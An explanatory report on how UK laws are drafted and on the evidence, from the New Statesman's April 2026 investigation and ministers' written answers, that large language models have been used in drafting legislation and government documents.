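# The UK government's use of AI to draft laws and documents

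## How British laws and government documents are written

The UK government uses large language models (LLMs) for some of its lawmaking and official writing. An LLM is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude run on LLMs. Many civil servants have such a chatbot at work, and a team inside government has built other tools for tasks such as searching the statute book. In April 2026 the New Statesman, a political magazine, reported that text from an LLM had entered an act of Parliament. Judging that report requires some knowledge of how an act is written, because many people work on the text and an LLM could be used at several stages, with quite different consequences.

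### From a policy to an act

Acts of Parliament are primary legislation, and each one begins as a bill. Most of the bills that become law come from the government, and the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) drafts them. The OPC is a small team within the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. William Gladstone created the OPC in 1869 at the suggestion of Henry Thring, a Treasury lawyer who had noticed how uneven the departments' own drafting was. It began with two drafters and a few clerks. Brecknell (2026), who interviewed its present head, Jessica de Mounteney, for the magazine Civil Service World, reported that it had around 50 people.

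A bill starts when ministers decide to make a change that existing law does not allow them to make. Officials in the department work out the detail. Lawyers from the Government Legal Department, which supplies most departments with their legal teams, then write instructions to the OPC. These explain the current law and how the minister wants to change it, normally in ordinary prose rather than draft clauses. Formally, the OPC takes its instructions from these lawyers, not from the department itself.

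The drafters write a version, the department comments, and the drafters write another. In de Mounteney's ideal case, the instructions are complete from the start and two drafts are enough. This sometimes happens with land law reform, because the Law Commission may have spent years on the policy beforehand. At the other extreme, the drafters get little more than an idea and work out the rest with the department's lawyers and officials. She gave the example of the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025, which Parliament passed in a single day. When work on it began, it was clear that the government would need a law very soon, but not what the law should do.

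Drafters do not decide policy, but de Mounteney told Brecknell that drafting problems are often hard to distinguish from policy decisions, and that when something is very hard to draft, the policy usually does not make sense. The OPC sometimes has to explain to a department that its proposal would not change the law. The slow exchange of drafts is therefore partly a test of the policy, and a clause produced without it may read well even though the policy has not been tested in this way.

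The sponsoring department, not the OPC, writes the explanatory notes, which describe in plain language what each provision does. The government publishes the notes with the bill and a revised version with the act, but they are not part of either.

Business managers in the Cabinet Office then schedule the bill and choose which House will take it first. Introduction, or first reading, is a formality. At second reading, members debate the principle of the bill. A committee then goes through it clause by clause, the whole House considers further changes at report stage, and third reading is a final debate on the bill as it then stands. The other House repeats the process. Both Houses must normally agree on the same text, so a disputed bill can pass back and forth several times before it receives royal assent (the monarch's formal agreement) and becomes an act. Many provisions take effect only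 on a date that a minister sets later.

Members of either House can propose amendments, and the government proposes many to its own bills. De Mounteney's predecessor, Elizabeth Gardiner, compared the experience to making an elephant and then hearing that the legislators had wanted a crocodile. Backbench MPs, who have no department to support them, can get help with their own bills and amendments from the Public Bill Office, a team of House of Commons officials. In a reply in Parallel Parliament's *Legislative Drafting* (2026), Nick Smith, answering for the House of Commons Commission, explained that the MP who presents the bill or tables the amendment takes responsibility for the text.

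All this makes it hard to trace who wrote any one phrase. The public can compare the bill as introduced with each later version and see which amendment added which words, but the instructions and the drafts from before introduction normally stay inside government. If a drafter or departmental lawyer took a sentence from an LLM at that stage, the published record would not show it.

Acts also keep changing after royal assent, because most new acts amend old ones. De Mounteney spent three years consolidating decades of health service law into a pair of acts passed in 2006, about 500 pages in total, and within a year or two new policy had begun to add sections between hers. Much of a drafter's work is therefore reading, since they have to know the existing law, as amended, before changing it, and also which matters belong to the devolved governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

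### Secondary legislation

An act often sets out a framework and gives ministers the power to fill in the rest. The regulations and orders they make under such powers are secondary legislation, and most take the form of statutory instruments. These set fees, dates, technical standards and benefit rates, among other things, and are as binding as an act. Some acts allow ministers to use secondary legislation to amend primary legislation.

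Statutory instruments are also far more numerous than acts. Parliament passed 57 public general acts in 2023, while the numbered series of statutory instruments for that year ran past 1,400, including Welsh instruments. That is more than the OPC could draft, and departments generally draft their own, as Smith's answer in Parallel Parliament confirms. The Government Legal Department lawyers who write the instructions for bills do most of this work.

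Parliament examines statutory instruments less closely than bills. Under the more common "negative" procedure, an instrument becomes or remains law unless either House objects within a set period, usually 40 days. More important instruments need a vote of approval, after a debate that is often short. Members normally can't change the wording under either procedure, and they almost always accept the instrument as written. The House of Commons did not vote one down from 1979 into the 2020s. Committees do check instruments for defective drafting and points of policy interest, and the courts, which cannot strike down an act, can quash an instrument that goes beyond the minister's powers. Still, fewer people have a chance to catch a mistake in a statutory instrument than in a bill, so using an LLM to draft instruments is probably the more pressing concern.

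### The papers around a law

Any substantial law comes with many other documents. A consultation paper sets out a proposal and invites the public to respond. An impact assessment estimates the proposal's costs and benefits. Officials send ministers submissions, which explain a decision they have to make and recommend an answer. Officials also write briefings to prepare ministers for meetings and debates, and often draft their speeches.

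Only the act or the instrument has legal force, but these papers can still matter in court. Judges may consult explanatory notes for the background to a provision, and since Pepper v Hart (1992) they have been able to look at a minister's clear statement in Parliament when the words of an act are ambiguous. When someone challenges a government decision, the submission may be the best evidence of what the minister knew. If a minister consults but does not consider the responses conscientiously, a court may overturn the decision. An error in one of these papers does not change the text of the law, but it can mislead the people who vote on the law, make decisions under it or try to obey it.

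### How a language model produces text

An LLM writes one token at a time, each a word or piece of a word. It calculates a probability for every token that could follow the text so far, adds one of the likelier ones and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Developers train the model by running it over a huge body of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The basic procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. Because statutes follow a rigid pattern, a model can produce a convincing section number and act title for a section that doesn't exist. A false statement, source or quotation that an LLM presents as true is called a hallucination. Developers reduce hallucinations by training models to express uncertainty and by connecting them to search tools, so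 that the real statute is part of the text from which the model continues. This helps a good deal, but the model can still retrieve the wrong provision or summarise the right one badly.

### Four different uses

"The government uses AI to draft laws" could describe any of four activities, and they carry different risks.

The narrowest use of AI is composing legal text. Someone asks an LLM for a clause, definition or amendment, then puts the text, perhaps after editing it, into a bill or statutory instrument. Any mistake that nobody catches becomes law and stays in force until someone amends it.

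When a model is used to check a draft, people still write the text. A lawyer gives the model a finished draft and asks it to find broken cross-references, terms whose meaning changes within the text, or older acts that need a matching amendment. The model may miss a fault or report one that is not there. The lawyer can look into each false alarm, so the greater danger is that a report listing no faults makes everyone less careful.

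Documents about a law include explanatory notes, briefings and speeches. According to Brecknell, part of Lex, the government's legal search tool, can generate explanatory notes. Staff use general chatbots to write briefings and emails, including Microsoft's Copilot and Redbox, which the government built for them. The text these tools produce has no legal force, even if it looks official.

Reading in bulk means using a model to search, sort or summarise more material than officials have time to read. *Building a Better Britain with AI*, the home page of the Incubator for AI, describes two such tools: Lex, which searches UK law back to 1267, and Consult, which analyses responses to public consultations. The likely failure is that a tool omits or distorts something and nobody notices, because nobody has time to check its output against all the material.

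In practice these uses overlap. A lawyer who asks a model to check a draft and accepts its suggested replacement has let it write a few words of law. An official who uses a chatbot to tidy up the instructions to the OPC has only produced a document, but a phrase from it may end up in the clause. The distinctions still matter because evidence of one use is often taken as evidence of another. For example, a department's use of an LLM to summarise consultation responses is not evidence that it used one to write its regulations.

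### Who runs government AI

The two most important teams are the Government Digital Service (GDS) and the Incubator for AI (i.AI). GDS, which dates from 2011, builds and runs the government's online services. The deputy prime minister set up i.AI in November 2023 as a Cabinet Office team to help departments use AI, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2024). The team later built Humphrey, a set of tools for civil servants that includes Lex, Redbox and Consult.

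GDS and i.AI both began in the Cabinet Office. After Labour won the election of July 2024, the new government moved them to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to "unite efforts in the digital transformation of public services under one department", according to DSIT's *GDS response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Call for Evidence*. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state, told the Commons that he had combined GDS, i.AI and several smaller units into a single "digital centre" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The enlarged organisation kept the name Government Digital Service, and i.AI has been part of it since then, according to the government's page on the *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*.

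Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, sets out how DSIT's work was split among three departments. Science and innovation went to the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. GDS went to the culture department, which became the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the AI Security Institute and the job of getting the civil service to adopt AI.

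The Government Digital Service (GDS) lists itself as part of the culture department. i.AI is very probably there too, but this is an inference, because the Cabinet Office did not mention the team in its fact sheet. Its home could be argued either way, since it belongs to GDS but works on public sector AI adoption. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop treats i.AI as having moved with GDS. Tom Loosemore, one of the founders of GDS, also placed i.AI under the culture department, according to Ball (2026) in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. But ministers had still not confirmed which DSIT teams were going where on 6 August, when Markson (2026) reported in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* that the chair of the Commons science and technology committee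 had written to three secretaries of state to ask. i.AI was still at work in September 2026, with more than 60 staff.

Opinions differ on how much it matters which department houses the digital centre. Trendall (2026), in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, reported that the same Commons committee had blamed the 2024 move for delays and concluded that the centre belonged in the Cabinet Office. Ball likewise attributes the early success of GDS to the Cabinet Office's power over reluctant departments. Dunlop is less sure, pointing out that GDS struggled to change departments from there too. She objects more strongly that the new minister for AI has responsibilities in two departments, neither of which contains GDS. If i.AI moved with GDS, the people who build Lex and Redbox answer to the culture secretary, while the Cabinet Office, which houses the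 OPC, is in charge of persuading officials to use AI.

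## What the New Statesman reported in April 2026

On 9 April 2026 the New Statesman published *The silent coup*, a long investigation by its business editor, Will Dunn, into how British governments came to embrace AI. Dunn (2026) argued that ministers are handing political power to software that American and Chinese companies control. Most of the article is about that struggle for power, including the attempts of Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's adviser, to bypass the civil service, the sale of the British AI company DeepMind to Google, and the rivalry between government units that all wanted to be in charge of AI. His claim that AI has already helped to write a law takes up the opening paragraph. He returns to the subject near the end, but only to ask whether AI should write laws, and adds nothing there about that law.

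Dunn interviewed dozens of current and former officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, most of whom asked him not to name them. He added in the magazine's newsletter that the interviews took a year and that he had also spoken to ministers. Anonymity is normal in reporting on the civil service, since officials risk their jobs by talking to journalists without permission. But it leaves readers with very uneven evidence, ranging from claims backed by a former head of the civil service on the record to claims with no source at all.

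| Claim in the article | Where it comes from | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Text from an LLM is in an act of Parliament | Dunn's own statement, after speaking to an official who works on AI in government | Unnamed official |
| Officials decided not to publicise this | The same official, whom Dunn quotes in part | Unnamed official |
| AI is already writing British laws | Dunn's generalisation from the one act | Author's inference |
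| Officials use AI to draft emails and summarise ministers' briefings | No source given for these uses | Author's summary |
| MPs deliver speeches that a chatbot wrote | Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative MP and former security minister | Named person |
| The cabinet became enthusiastic about AI in November 2024 | Simon Case, then cabinet secretary | Named person |
| AI is "a £45bn jackpot" for the public sector | Peter Kyle, then science and technology secretary | Public statement |
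| AI helped to analyse departments' bids for money in 2025 | The June 2025 Spending Review, as Dunn describes it | Public document |
| One company's AI products analyse new education and defence policies | A representative of that company | Unnamed person with a product to sell |
| The government has awarded more than £476 million in AI consultancy contracts | Dunn's own count | Public records |
| Reliance on foreign models gives power to whoever controls them | Dunn's argument, which his interviewees thought reasonable | Author's inference |

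### The text in an act of Parliament

Dunn's story begins on 20 April 2025, when an official emailed colleagues an article from that day's Financial Times. According to its headline, the United Arab Emirates would be the first country to use AI to write laws. The officials, who all worked on bringing AI into government, found this funny. One later told Dunn they had been tempted to say "We got there first", but they kept quiet because they did not think Britain was competing to produce "the first AI-written line of legislation".

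Dunn states in his own words, straight after the two quotations, that an act contains text from an LLM. He quotes no official saying so outright. Journalists often write up confidential interviews this way, and there is little reason to doubt that officials told him so, but it is much less clear how they knew. People who introduce AI tools to departments do not usually draft bills. Dunn's official may have watched a drafter paste the text in or heard about it from someone else. Dunn does not mention a second person who confirmed it, and he prints no response on the point from the OPC or the Cabinet Office.

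The joke also compares two different things. The Financial Times' *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025) described a national plan for AI to help write new laws and to review and amend existing ones, while the British "first" may have been a single line.

The article's most important omission is how much of the text came from AI. If a drafter needed a list of vehicles for a definition, asked a chatbot for suggestions and copied one phrase, the chatbot would have contributed about as much as a thesaurus. The official's word "line" would fit a case like this, though the official may not have meant it literally.

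Asking the model to redraft a clause is a bigger step. The drafter has already settled the legal content and wants the wording to be clearer or shorter, but the model could make a small change in meaning. For example, changing "may" to "must" turns a power into a duty, and changing "and" to "or" means a person who had to meet two conditions now has to meet only one. A careful drafter would catch this by comparing the two versions, but the new one will probably read more smoothly, which makes it easy to approve.

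If the model wrote a whole section from a description of the policy, it would probably fill in points that nobody had decided, such as whom the rule covers, what exceptions it allows and what happens to someone who breaks it. The usual exchange of drafts would reveal that these points were undecided, but people could miss this in a section that looks complete.

Dunn does not identify the passage either, so readers can't tell what legal effect it has. It could be a section heading, which has little, or a definition or criminal offence, which can decide a court case. If the passage were known, the published versions of the bill would also show whether it was there from the start or added by an amendment, perhaps from an MP or peer outside government who had used a chatbot. The officials' "we" is weak evidence that the text came from government.

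Dunn also does not name the act, so nobody can ask the responsible minister who checked the text. If the officials meant their joke literally, the text was already law by 20 April 2025. It probably dates from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and chatbots came into wide use. Many acts fit those dates. If the officials meant a bill that was still going through Parliament, the act could be as recent as the spring of 2026.

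The risk also depends on which model was used. A general chatbot without access to the statute book would have been riskier than a legal search tool, and the models of 2023 and 2024 invented cross-references far more often than those of late 2026. Knowing the product would also show whether the text of an unpublished bill had left government systems, as it would have if someone had pasted it into a public chatbot. Dunn's wider argument about foreign control depends on whose software influenced the act, which he can't show without identifying the product.

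It is quite likely that a few words in some act came from an LLM. Many officials had access to chatbots by early 2025, and so many people draft and reword a law that it would be surprising if none of them had ever used one. But Dunn's next sentence, "British laws are already being written by AI", describes a continuing practice across many laws, and he offers no evidence of that beyond the one act.

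### Emails, briefings and speeches

According to Dunn, AI is part of "every conversation" in government. He says it drafts emails between officials, summarises ministers' briefings and composes speeches for the House of Commons. He gives no source for the emails and briefings, though neither use is surprising. His own reporting shows that "every" is an exaggeration. A former adviser at DSIT complained to him that staff there could not use the AI tools they were supposed to be making policy for. DSIT shared a server with the Cabinet Office, and senior DSIT officials worried that embarrassing questions to the government's internal chatbot might appear on a screen in Downing Street. A Cabinet Office source told Dunn that they could not see DSIT's data and would not have been interested in it anyway. The episode seems to date from the department's early days, and access has become much easier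 since, but it shows how unevenly these tools spread.

Some of his other examples have little to do with government writing. The Bank of England uses machine learning to inform its interest rate decisions, but machine learning covers much more than LLMs, including forecasting systems that produce no text. The BBC uses AI to redraft articles and Oxford University gives its students access to OpenAI's products, but neither is part of the government.

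Dunn has better evidence for the speeches. Tugendhat told him that he had sat through three hours of debate in which speech after speech used the same phrases, until he stood up and accused his fellow MPs of reading out press releases from ChatGPT. He thought the giveaway was the opening "I rise to speak", which is common in the US Congress and which chatbots tend to produce when asked for a political speech. Other MPs played "ChatGPT bingo", listening for typical chatbot wording. All this proves little about any one speech, since British MPs used the phrase long before chatbots existed, but it is more convincing as a sign of a general change.

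In September 2026 the Economist published an analysis that supports Dunn's account. It appeared in Croatian as Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), and found that speakers in UK parliamentary debates had composed roughly one word in ten with the help of AI, which can mean anything from light polishing to a complete speech. Most members of Parliament are not ministers, so the figure is evidence about politicians more than about the civil service. Because speeches are long and public, the use of AI in them is the one part of Dunn's account that outsiders can test on a large scale. The same method would not work well on an act, because a clause is usually short and statutory language is so formulaic that a human drafter and an LLM may produce nearly the same words.

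### The cabinet meeting of November 2024

Dunn traces the government's enthusiasm for AI to a cabinet meeting in November 2024. Patrick Vallance, then the science minister, introduced Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind who had just shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Hassabis told ministers that AI would transform the state along with the rest of the world. He said LLMs would bring economic growth and make government faster by taking over administrative work from civil servants. Keir Starmer, the prime minister at the time, told his colleagues to be optimistic about the technology.

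The named witness is Simon Case, who attended cabinet as cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. He recalled "real enthusiasm" among ministers who had recently discovered how hard their jobs were. He paraphrased their thinking as "This is the way out of this problem." Case was well placed to judge the mood, but his account is one person's memory, more than a year later, of what other people were thinking. Dunn does not say who told him what Hassabis said in his talk. The government normally keeps cabinet minutes closed for 20 years, so a better account would have to come from someone else who was in the room.

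Dunn and Case both describe ministers who had been in office for about two months, but Labour won the election in early July 2024, so by November they had been in office for four months. Either the two-month figure is imprecise or the meeting took place earlier in the autumn.

Dunn also writes that the cabinet agreed the government's commitment to AI at this meeting, "long before" the public heard about it. This seems inconsistent with the public record. In his foreword to the response to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer wrote that he had commissioned the plan from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, within days of the election. The government published it in January 2025, about two months after the meeting, and accepted all 50 of Clifford's recommendations, according to Civil Service World's *A ‘restless and relentless’ government*. Starmer announced at the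 same time that Clifford would work in Downing Street, with help from Hassabis. The policy was therefore well under way before Hassabis spoke. The meeting seems more likely to have persuaded the rest of the cabinet to support a policy the prime minister had already chosen.

Hassabis was hardly a neutral adviser, since Google, which owns DeepMind, sells AI to governments. Clifford and Tony Blair, who had also been talking to Starmer, influenced him too. Clifford was more cautious about how savings would be made. Months earlier he had warned that there were no convenient "holes" in government for AI to fill, and that parts of the state would first need a "hard and painful" rebuilding. According to Dunn, the cabinet did not discuss this. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* records that Vallance has since become chair of the prime minister's AI Taskforce.

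In Dunn's account of the meeting, ministers heard a general case for giving administrative work to LLMs. The account does not mention drafting laws, and there is no sign that anyone proposed or approved using LLMs on bills. If an official did put a chatbot's words into an act, it was probably a minor decision made at a low level, and the cabinet may never have heard of it.

### Dunn's later account

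Dunn discussed the article at length on 14 May 2026 on Tech Won't Save Us, a podcast critical of the technology industry. The transcript is StationLM's *The UK Government’s AI Obsession is a Big Risk w/ Will Dunn* (2026). He called the text in an act the biggest thing he had learned from the civil servants he interviewed, and recalled that they had told him about it "almost quite glibly", while laughing about the story from the Emirates. Their tone could mean that they thought the matter trivial, which would fit a copied phrase better than a whole section, or that they had stopped noticing how odd it might look to others.

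Dunn did not name the act, the passage or the model. He joked that Britain had spent years arguing over whether Brussels should write its laws and had then brought in a machine, saying "We want OpenAI to do it." He has never identified OpenAI as the source of the text. But the summary above the transcript lists OpenAI as the main company whose models the government is adopting for "policy writing", and a reader who relied on that summary could easily think Dunn had found that OpenAI's model wrote the passage.

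Dunn was also more positive about some uses than he had been in the magazine. He praised a tool that sorts letters to a government department by urgency. Someone who had worked on it told him that the department received thousands of letters a year, and that some senders had died by the time staff had sorted the letters by hand and replied to the most urgent. He saw similar value in automatic transcripts for the courts, provided someone checks them.

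Five days later, Thomas-Symonds (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Cabinet Office* that officials use AI to help draft legislation, most commonly to check and critique drafts. This is the nearest thing to official confirmation, but he did not name an act either. As of early December 2026, the act has still not been publicly identified.

### Errors in second-hand accounts

Retellings of the story turned one reported passage into a general practice. In *The UK Government’s AI Obsession Is a Big Risk w/ Will Dunn*, the Nation's page for the podcast, Marx wrote that the government "is using chatbots to write laws without public consultation". PulseAugur's *UK government uses AI chatbots to write laws, sparking risk concerns*, a news summary that an LLM wrote from a single source, made the general claim in its headline without qualification. Similarly, the New Statesman's page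 for its own podcast, *AI is embedded in the British state*, puts "drafting legislation" first in a list of things that AI now does for the state. Dunn had already generalised in his opening paragraph, so the people who repeated him are only partly to blame.

The phrase "without public consultation" is also misleading because the government may well have held a formal consultation on the unnamed act, and Parliament certainly debated and passed it. Dunn reported that officials did not tell the public where some of the words came from. That is a fair complaint about openness, but nobody bypassed the normal lawmaking process.

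His claim is also about an act. He reports nothing about secondary legislation, so the New Statesman is not a source for the claim that AI has written regulations. Some statutory instruments may well contain LLM text, though, and the minister's answer of 19 May covers both kinds of law.

The £45 billion claim has changed the most in the retelling. In the article, it helps explain why AI appealed to a cabinet that was short of money. Dunn first cites an estimate of £37 billion a year, published in 2024 by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, and then Kyle's "jackpot" remark, which gave the £45 billion figure the following year, after the cabinet meeting. In the podcast, Dunn combined the two, describing people coming to the new government and telling it that AI could save £45 billion a year. Neither version is about drafting bills. Microsoft describes the sum as the goal of a much broader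 effort to modernise public services, and the OPC employs too few people for drafting alone to save that much.

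## What ministers told Parliament, and whether it can be checked

On 10 April 2026, the day after the New Statesman published its investigation, an MP asked DSIT in a written question whether it had used AI to help draft legislation or policy in the past 12 months. A minister has to answer such questions in writing and on the record. Within ten days at least 16 other departments had received the same question, and the environment department received it in May.

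Sir John Hayes, a Conservative MP, tabled most of the questions, according to Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Hayes*, which republishes his questions and the replies. He probably tabled the rest too, since they use almost the same words. Hayes has tabled 1,751 written questions so far in this Parliament, on many subjects, and he was asking about AI before the article appeared. UK Parliament's *Ofqual* (2025) shows that in February 2025 he asked what the exam regulator was using AI for. Still, the timing makes it likely that the article prompted this series, though none of the questions mentioned it or asked about a particular act.

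| Department | Question tabled | Reply on legislation | Reply on policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 14 April | Does not use AI to draft it | Officials use Copilot and an in-house chatbot |
| Environment | 13 May | No tools in use "at present"; has explored some to assist drafters | The same |
| Transport | 15 April | AI may summarise or improve readability, not generate content | The same |
| DSIT | 10 April | Ministers have not used AI to draft it | Ministers have not; officials have Copilot for their work generally |
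| Cabinet Office | 13 April, again 13 May | No answer before the session ended; then "most commonly used to check, critique" drafts | Refers to general guidance and training |
| Culture | 14 April | Same wording as the Cabinet Office | Teams can draft documents with approved tools |
| Education | 17 April | Same wording; lawyers finalise secondary legislation | AI helps to find and summarise information |
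| Wales Office | 20 April | Same wording, with "research" added | The same |
| Scotland Office | 20 April | Same wording; led no primary legislation that year | AI can assist; a human adviser is responsible |
| Northern Ireland Office | 20 April | Same wording | A human must check every use |
| Defence | 14 April | Officials may use LLMs to help draft it | The same |
| Housing | 13 April | Legislation teams use Copilot; purpose not stated | Policy teams use Copilot |
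| Energy | 17 April | AI supports "drafting"; an expert finalises legislation | The same |
| Business and Trade | 13 April | Not mentioned | AI helps to produce "initial drafts", of what is not stated |
| Home Office | 13 April | Not mentioned | AI helps with emails and documents |
| Justice | 13 April | Not mentioned | AI helps with brainstorming and "clarifying drafting" |
| Work and Pensions | 17 April | Staff have AI tools; nothing on drafting | The same |
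| Health | 17 April | No answer before the session ended | No answer |

### What the replies admit and avoid

The Cabinet Office matters most because the OPC is part of it. On 29 April, Thomas-Symonds replied that he had been unable to answer before prorogation, the formal end of a parliamentary session, when unanswered questions lapse. The department received the question again on 13 May, and he answered it on 19 May.

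Jo Stevens had already given nearly the same answer for the Wales Office on 27 April, two days before the Cabinet Office ran out of time (Parallel Parliament, *Wales Office*, 2026). Over the next two days ministers repeated it for Culture, Education, Scotland (Parallel Parliament, *Scotland Office*, 2026) and Northern Ireland (Parallel Parliament, *Northern Ireland Office*, 2026). Someone in government had evidently circulated a standard text, probably the Cabinet Office, though no department has confirmed this. The six replies therefore amount to roughly one piece of evidence, and they do not show that six departments each looked into their own practice and found the same thing.

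Thomas-Symonds's standard text said that AI is "most commonly" used to check drafts, which implies that officials also use it in less common ways that he did not list. He also wrote that AI "can be used to assist with the drafting of legislation". He gave an assurance that a lead human drafter remains responsible for the text, but this does not establish who or what composed it. A drafter can take responsibility for a clause that came from a chatbot, just as a minister takes responsibility for a speech that an adviser wrote. Because he answered for officials "across government departments", he never said what the Cabinet Office's own staff had done.

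The Treasury gave the most direct denial. In a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Treasury* (2026), Treasury minister Lucy Rigby wrote that the department does not use AI to draft legislation. Hayes had asked about the past 12 months, but Rigby answered in the present tense, which may just be a habit of official prose. Her denial also covers only the Treasury, while the OPC drafts the finance bills that set taxes. The Treasury does have tools that could draft legislation. In an earlier answer, also in Parallel Parliament's *Treasury*, the department listed "drafting, summarising and rewording text" among the possible uses of its two LLMs. Rigby's denial is therefore only about what staff do with these tools, as far as ministers know.

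DSIT's reply is the most evasive. The minister Kanishka Narayan answered in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) that "Ministers have not used AI for the drafting of legislation or policy". But the question was about the department, and ministers don't normally draft legislation. He wrote only that officials use approved tools such as Copilot "across the breadth of their work". DSIT then housed i.AI, so some of the officials behind the New Statesman's story may well have been on its staff.

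Two departments were more forthcoming. The Ministry of Defence replied that officials may use LLMs to help draft both policy and legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026). That is the plainest admission in the series, although the ministry confirmed only that officials are allowed to do this, not that any have. The housing department said its staff use Copilot, "including legislation and policy teams", as Beyond the Vote shows, but did not say what the legislation teams use it for.

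The business department said that it used AI for "initial drafts" and that a person must review and approve the output, but it did not say whether any of these were drafts of regulations. In Parallel Parliament's *Home Office* (2026), Sarah Jones listed emails, documents, presentations and transcripts of meetings, but did not answer the part of the question about legislation. She was the only minister to mention a rule that officials must make it clear where they have used AI. If they follow it, the Home Office's own files should show which papers a chatbot helped to write. She did not say whom officials have to tell. Jake Richards also left out legislation in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Justice* (2026), though one of the policy uses he listed, "clarifying drafting", could fairly describe rewording a clause.

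The Department for Transport replied that AI had not generated "policy or legislative content", but that staff might have used it to improve readability. This distinction between generating text and assisting with it is hard to maintain for a legal text, because a model makes a clause more readable by changing its words, and a court will interpret the new words.

Angela Eagle, replying for the environment department in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* (2026), similarly did not say whether any words from its AI trials had gone into a real instrument. She wrote that no AI tools were drafting legislation or policy "at present", but that the department had conducted "exploratory initiatives" to assist drafters.

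### Whether they fit the New Statesman's claim

No minister confirmed that an act contains text from an LLM, and none denied it for the government as a whole. Their replies are only slightly more consistent with the claim being true than with its being false.

The question also covered too short a period. A question tabled in mid-April 2026 about "the past 12 months" went back only to mid-April 2025, and the one that the Cabinet Office finally answered went back only to May 2025. Taken literally, the officials' joke means that the text was already law by 20 April 2025. A department could have put a chatbot's words into an act in 2024 and truthfully answered no.

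Vague answers are not good evidence of a cover-up either, because a careful minister would avoid a flat denial even if they thought the story was nonsense. Under the ministerial code, ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament are expected to offer their resignation, and no minister can know what thousands of officials have typed into Copilot.

Northern Ireland's health minister gave a plainer answer, telling the Assembly member Patsy McGlone (2026), in *AQW 44971/22-27*, that the department had not used AI to help draft legislation or policy. The minister explained that the department was still writing its AI policy. That is a reason why officials should not have used AI, but it does not prove that nobody did. The agriculture department gave a more guarded reply in *AQW 44969/22-27* (McGlone, 2026). It listed several documents and tasks that AI had helped with, then said that AI had not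 been used "to directly draft" legislation or policy.

An MP could still ask whether the OPC has included text from an LLM in any bill since November 2022, and if so, which bills. This narrower question would be harder to avoid, but ministers could answer it only if somebody had kept track of such text.

### What records exist

Hayes also put his question to the House of Commons. Officials in the Public Bill Office, who help backbenchers with bills and amendments, have access to Copilot Chat, but "no record is kept of whether or when Copilot is used", according to the reply in Parallel Parliament. If the House accepted a backbencher's amendment containing a chatbot's wording, that wording could become law without the Commons having any record that Copilot was used.

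In February 2026 Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House of Lords, said that the government also does not collect data on how many written parliamentary answers officials research or draft with AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026). Nobody outside the departments can therefore tell whether AI helped to write a given answer.

Where logs exist, they may not last. Redbox, the government's own chatbot, had about 2,000 users in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and Downing Street by February 2025. The official description, DSIT's *Redbox*, advised them to check its answers, "particularly if making any legal documentation", so i.AI had considered that people might use it for legal work. Redbox stored what users entered for only 30 days, and even administrators could not read it. If someone used it to word a clause that spring, the only remaining record is probably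 whatever that person saved.

Freedom of information requests are another way to check what ministers said. A requester who is refused can ask for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner, whereas an MP who gets an evasive written answer can do little except ask again or complain to a committee. But the law has exemptions for legally privileged material and for policymaking, and the instructions and drafts behind a bill are likely to fall under one or both.

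Australia's federal drafting office, also called the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, publishes a statement about its use of AI and sets a date for reviewing it. According to its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2026), the office is still trialling the technology. A statement like this gives legislators something specific to ask about, though it would not identify individual sentences that came from a model.

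### The transparency register

Britain has a public register of government algorithms, built on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The standard is a long form on which a public body states what a tool does, who is responsible for it, which model and data it uses, and what could go wrong. The body then publishes the form on the government's website. The standard dates from 2021, and central government departments have had to use it since 2024. The register held 59 records by May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* later counted 136, from 73 public bodies.

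The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a department to publish a record only if a tool has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or deals directly with the public. The first test probably doesn't cover the drafting of laws, because it is meant for operational decisions about particular people, organisations or groups, such as who gets a benefit. It generally leaves out tools that support broad policymaking.

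The policy covers, for example, a tool that summarises the public's responses to a consultation. It does not cover individual civil servants who use Copilot to transcribe and summarise meetings, or a tool that generates emails and financial reports. None of its examples is about drafting a bill, but a lawyer who asks Copilot to reword a clause is much closer to the uses that are not covered. A department would therefore probably not need a record for a chatbot that helped to word a criminal offence, although the driving standards agency has one for the algorithm that helps it decide which MOT garages to inspect.

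A few tools that can draft text do have entries. DSIT published one for Redbox in April 2025, and DBT's *Redbox* covers the business department's own version. Both describe a general assistant, and neither records any legislative drafting. The tool with the closest connection to bills is Parlex, which searches parliamentary debates and had about 400 pilot users. According to DSIT's *Parlex*, the teams that manage bills use it to research what MPs and peers think of a proposal. There appears to be no entry for Copilot, the Treasury's HMT-GPT or Lex, which searches the statute book.

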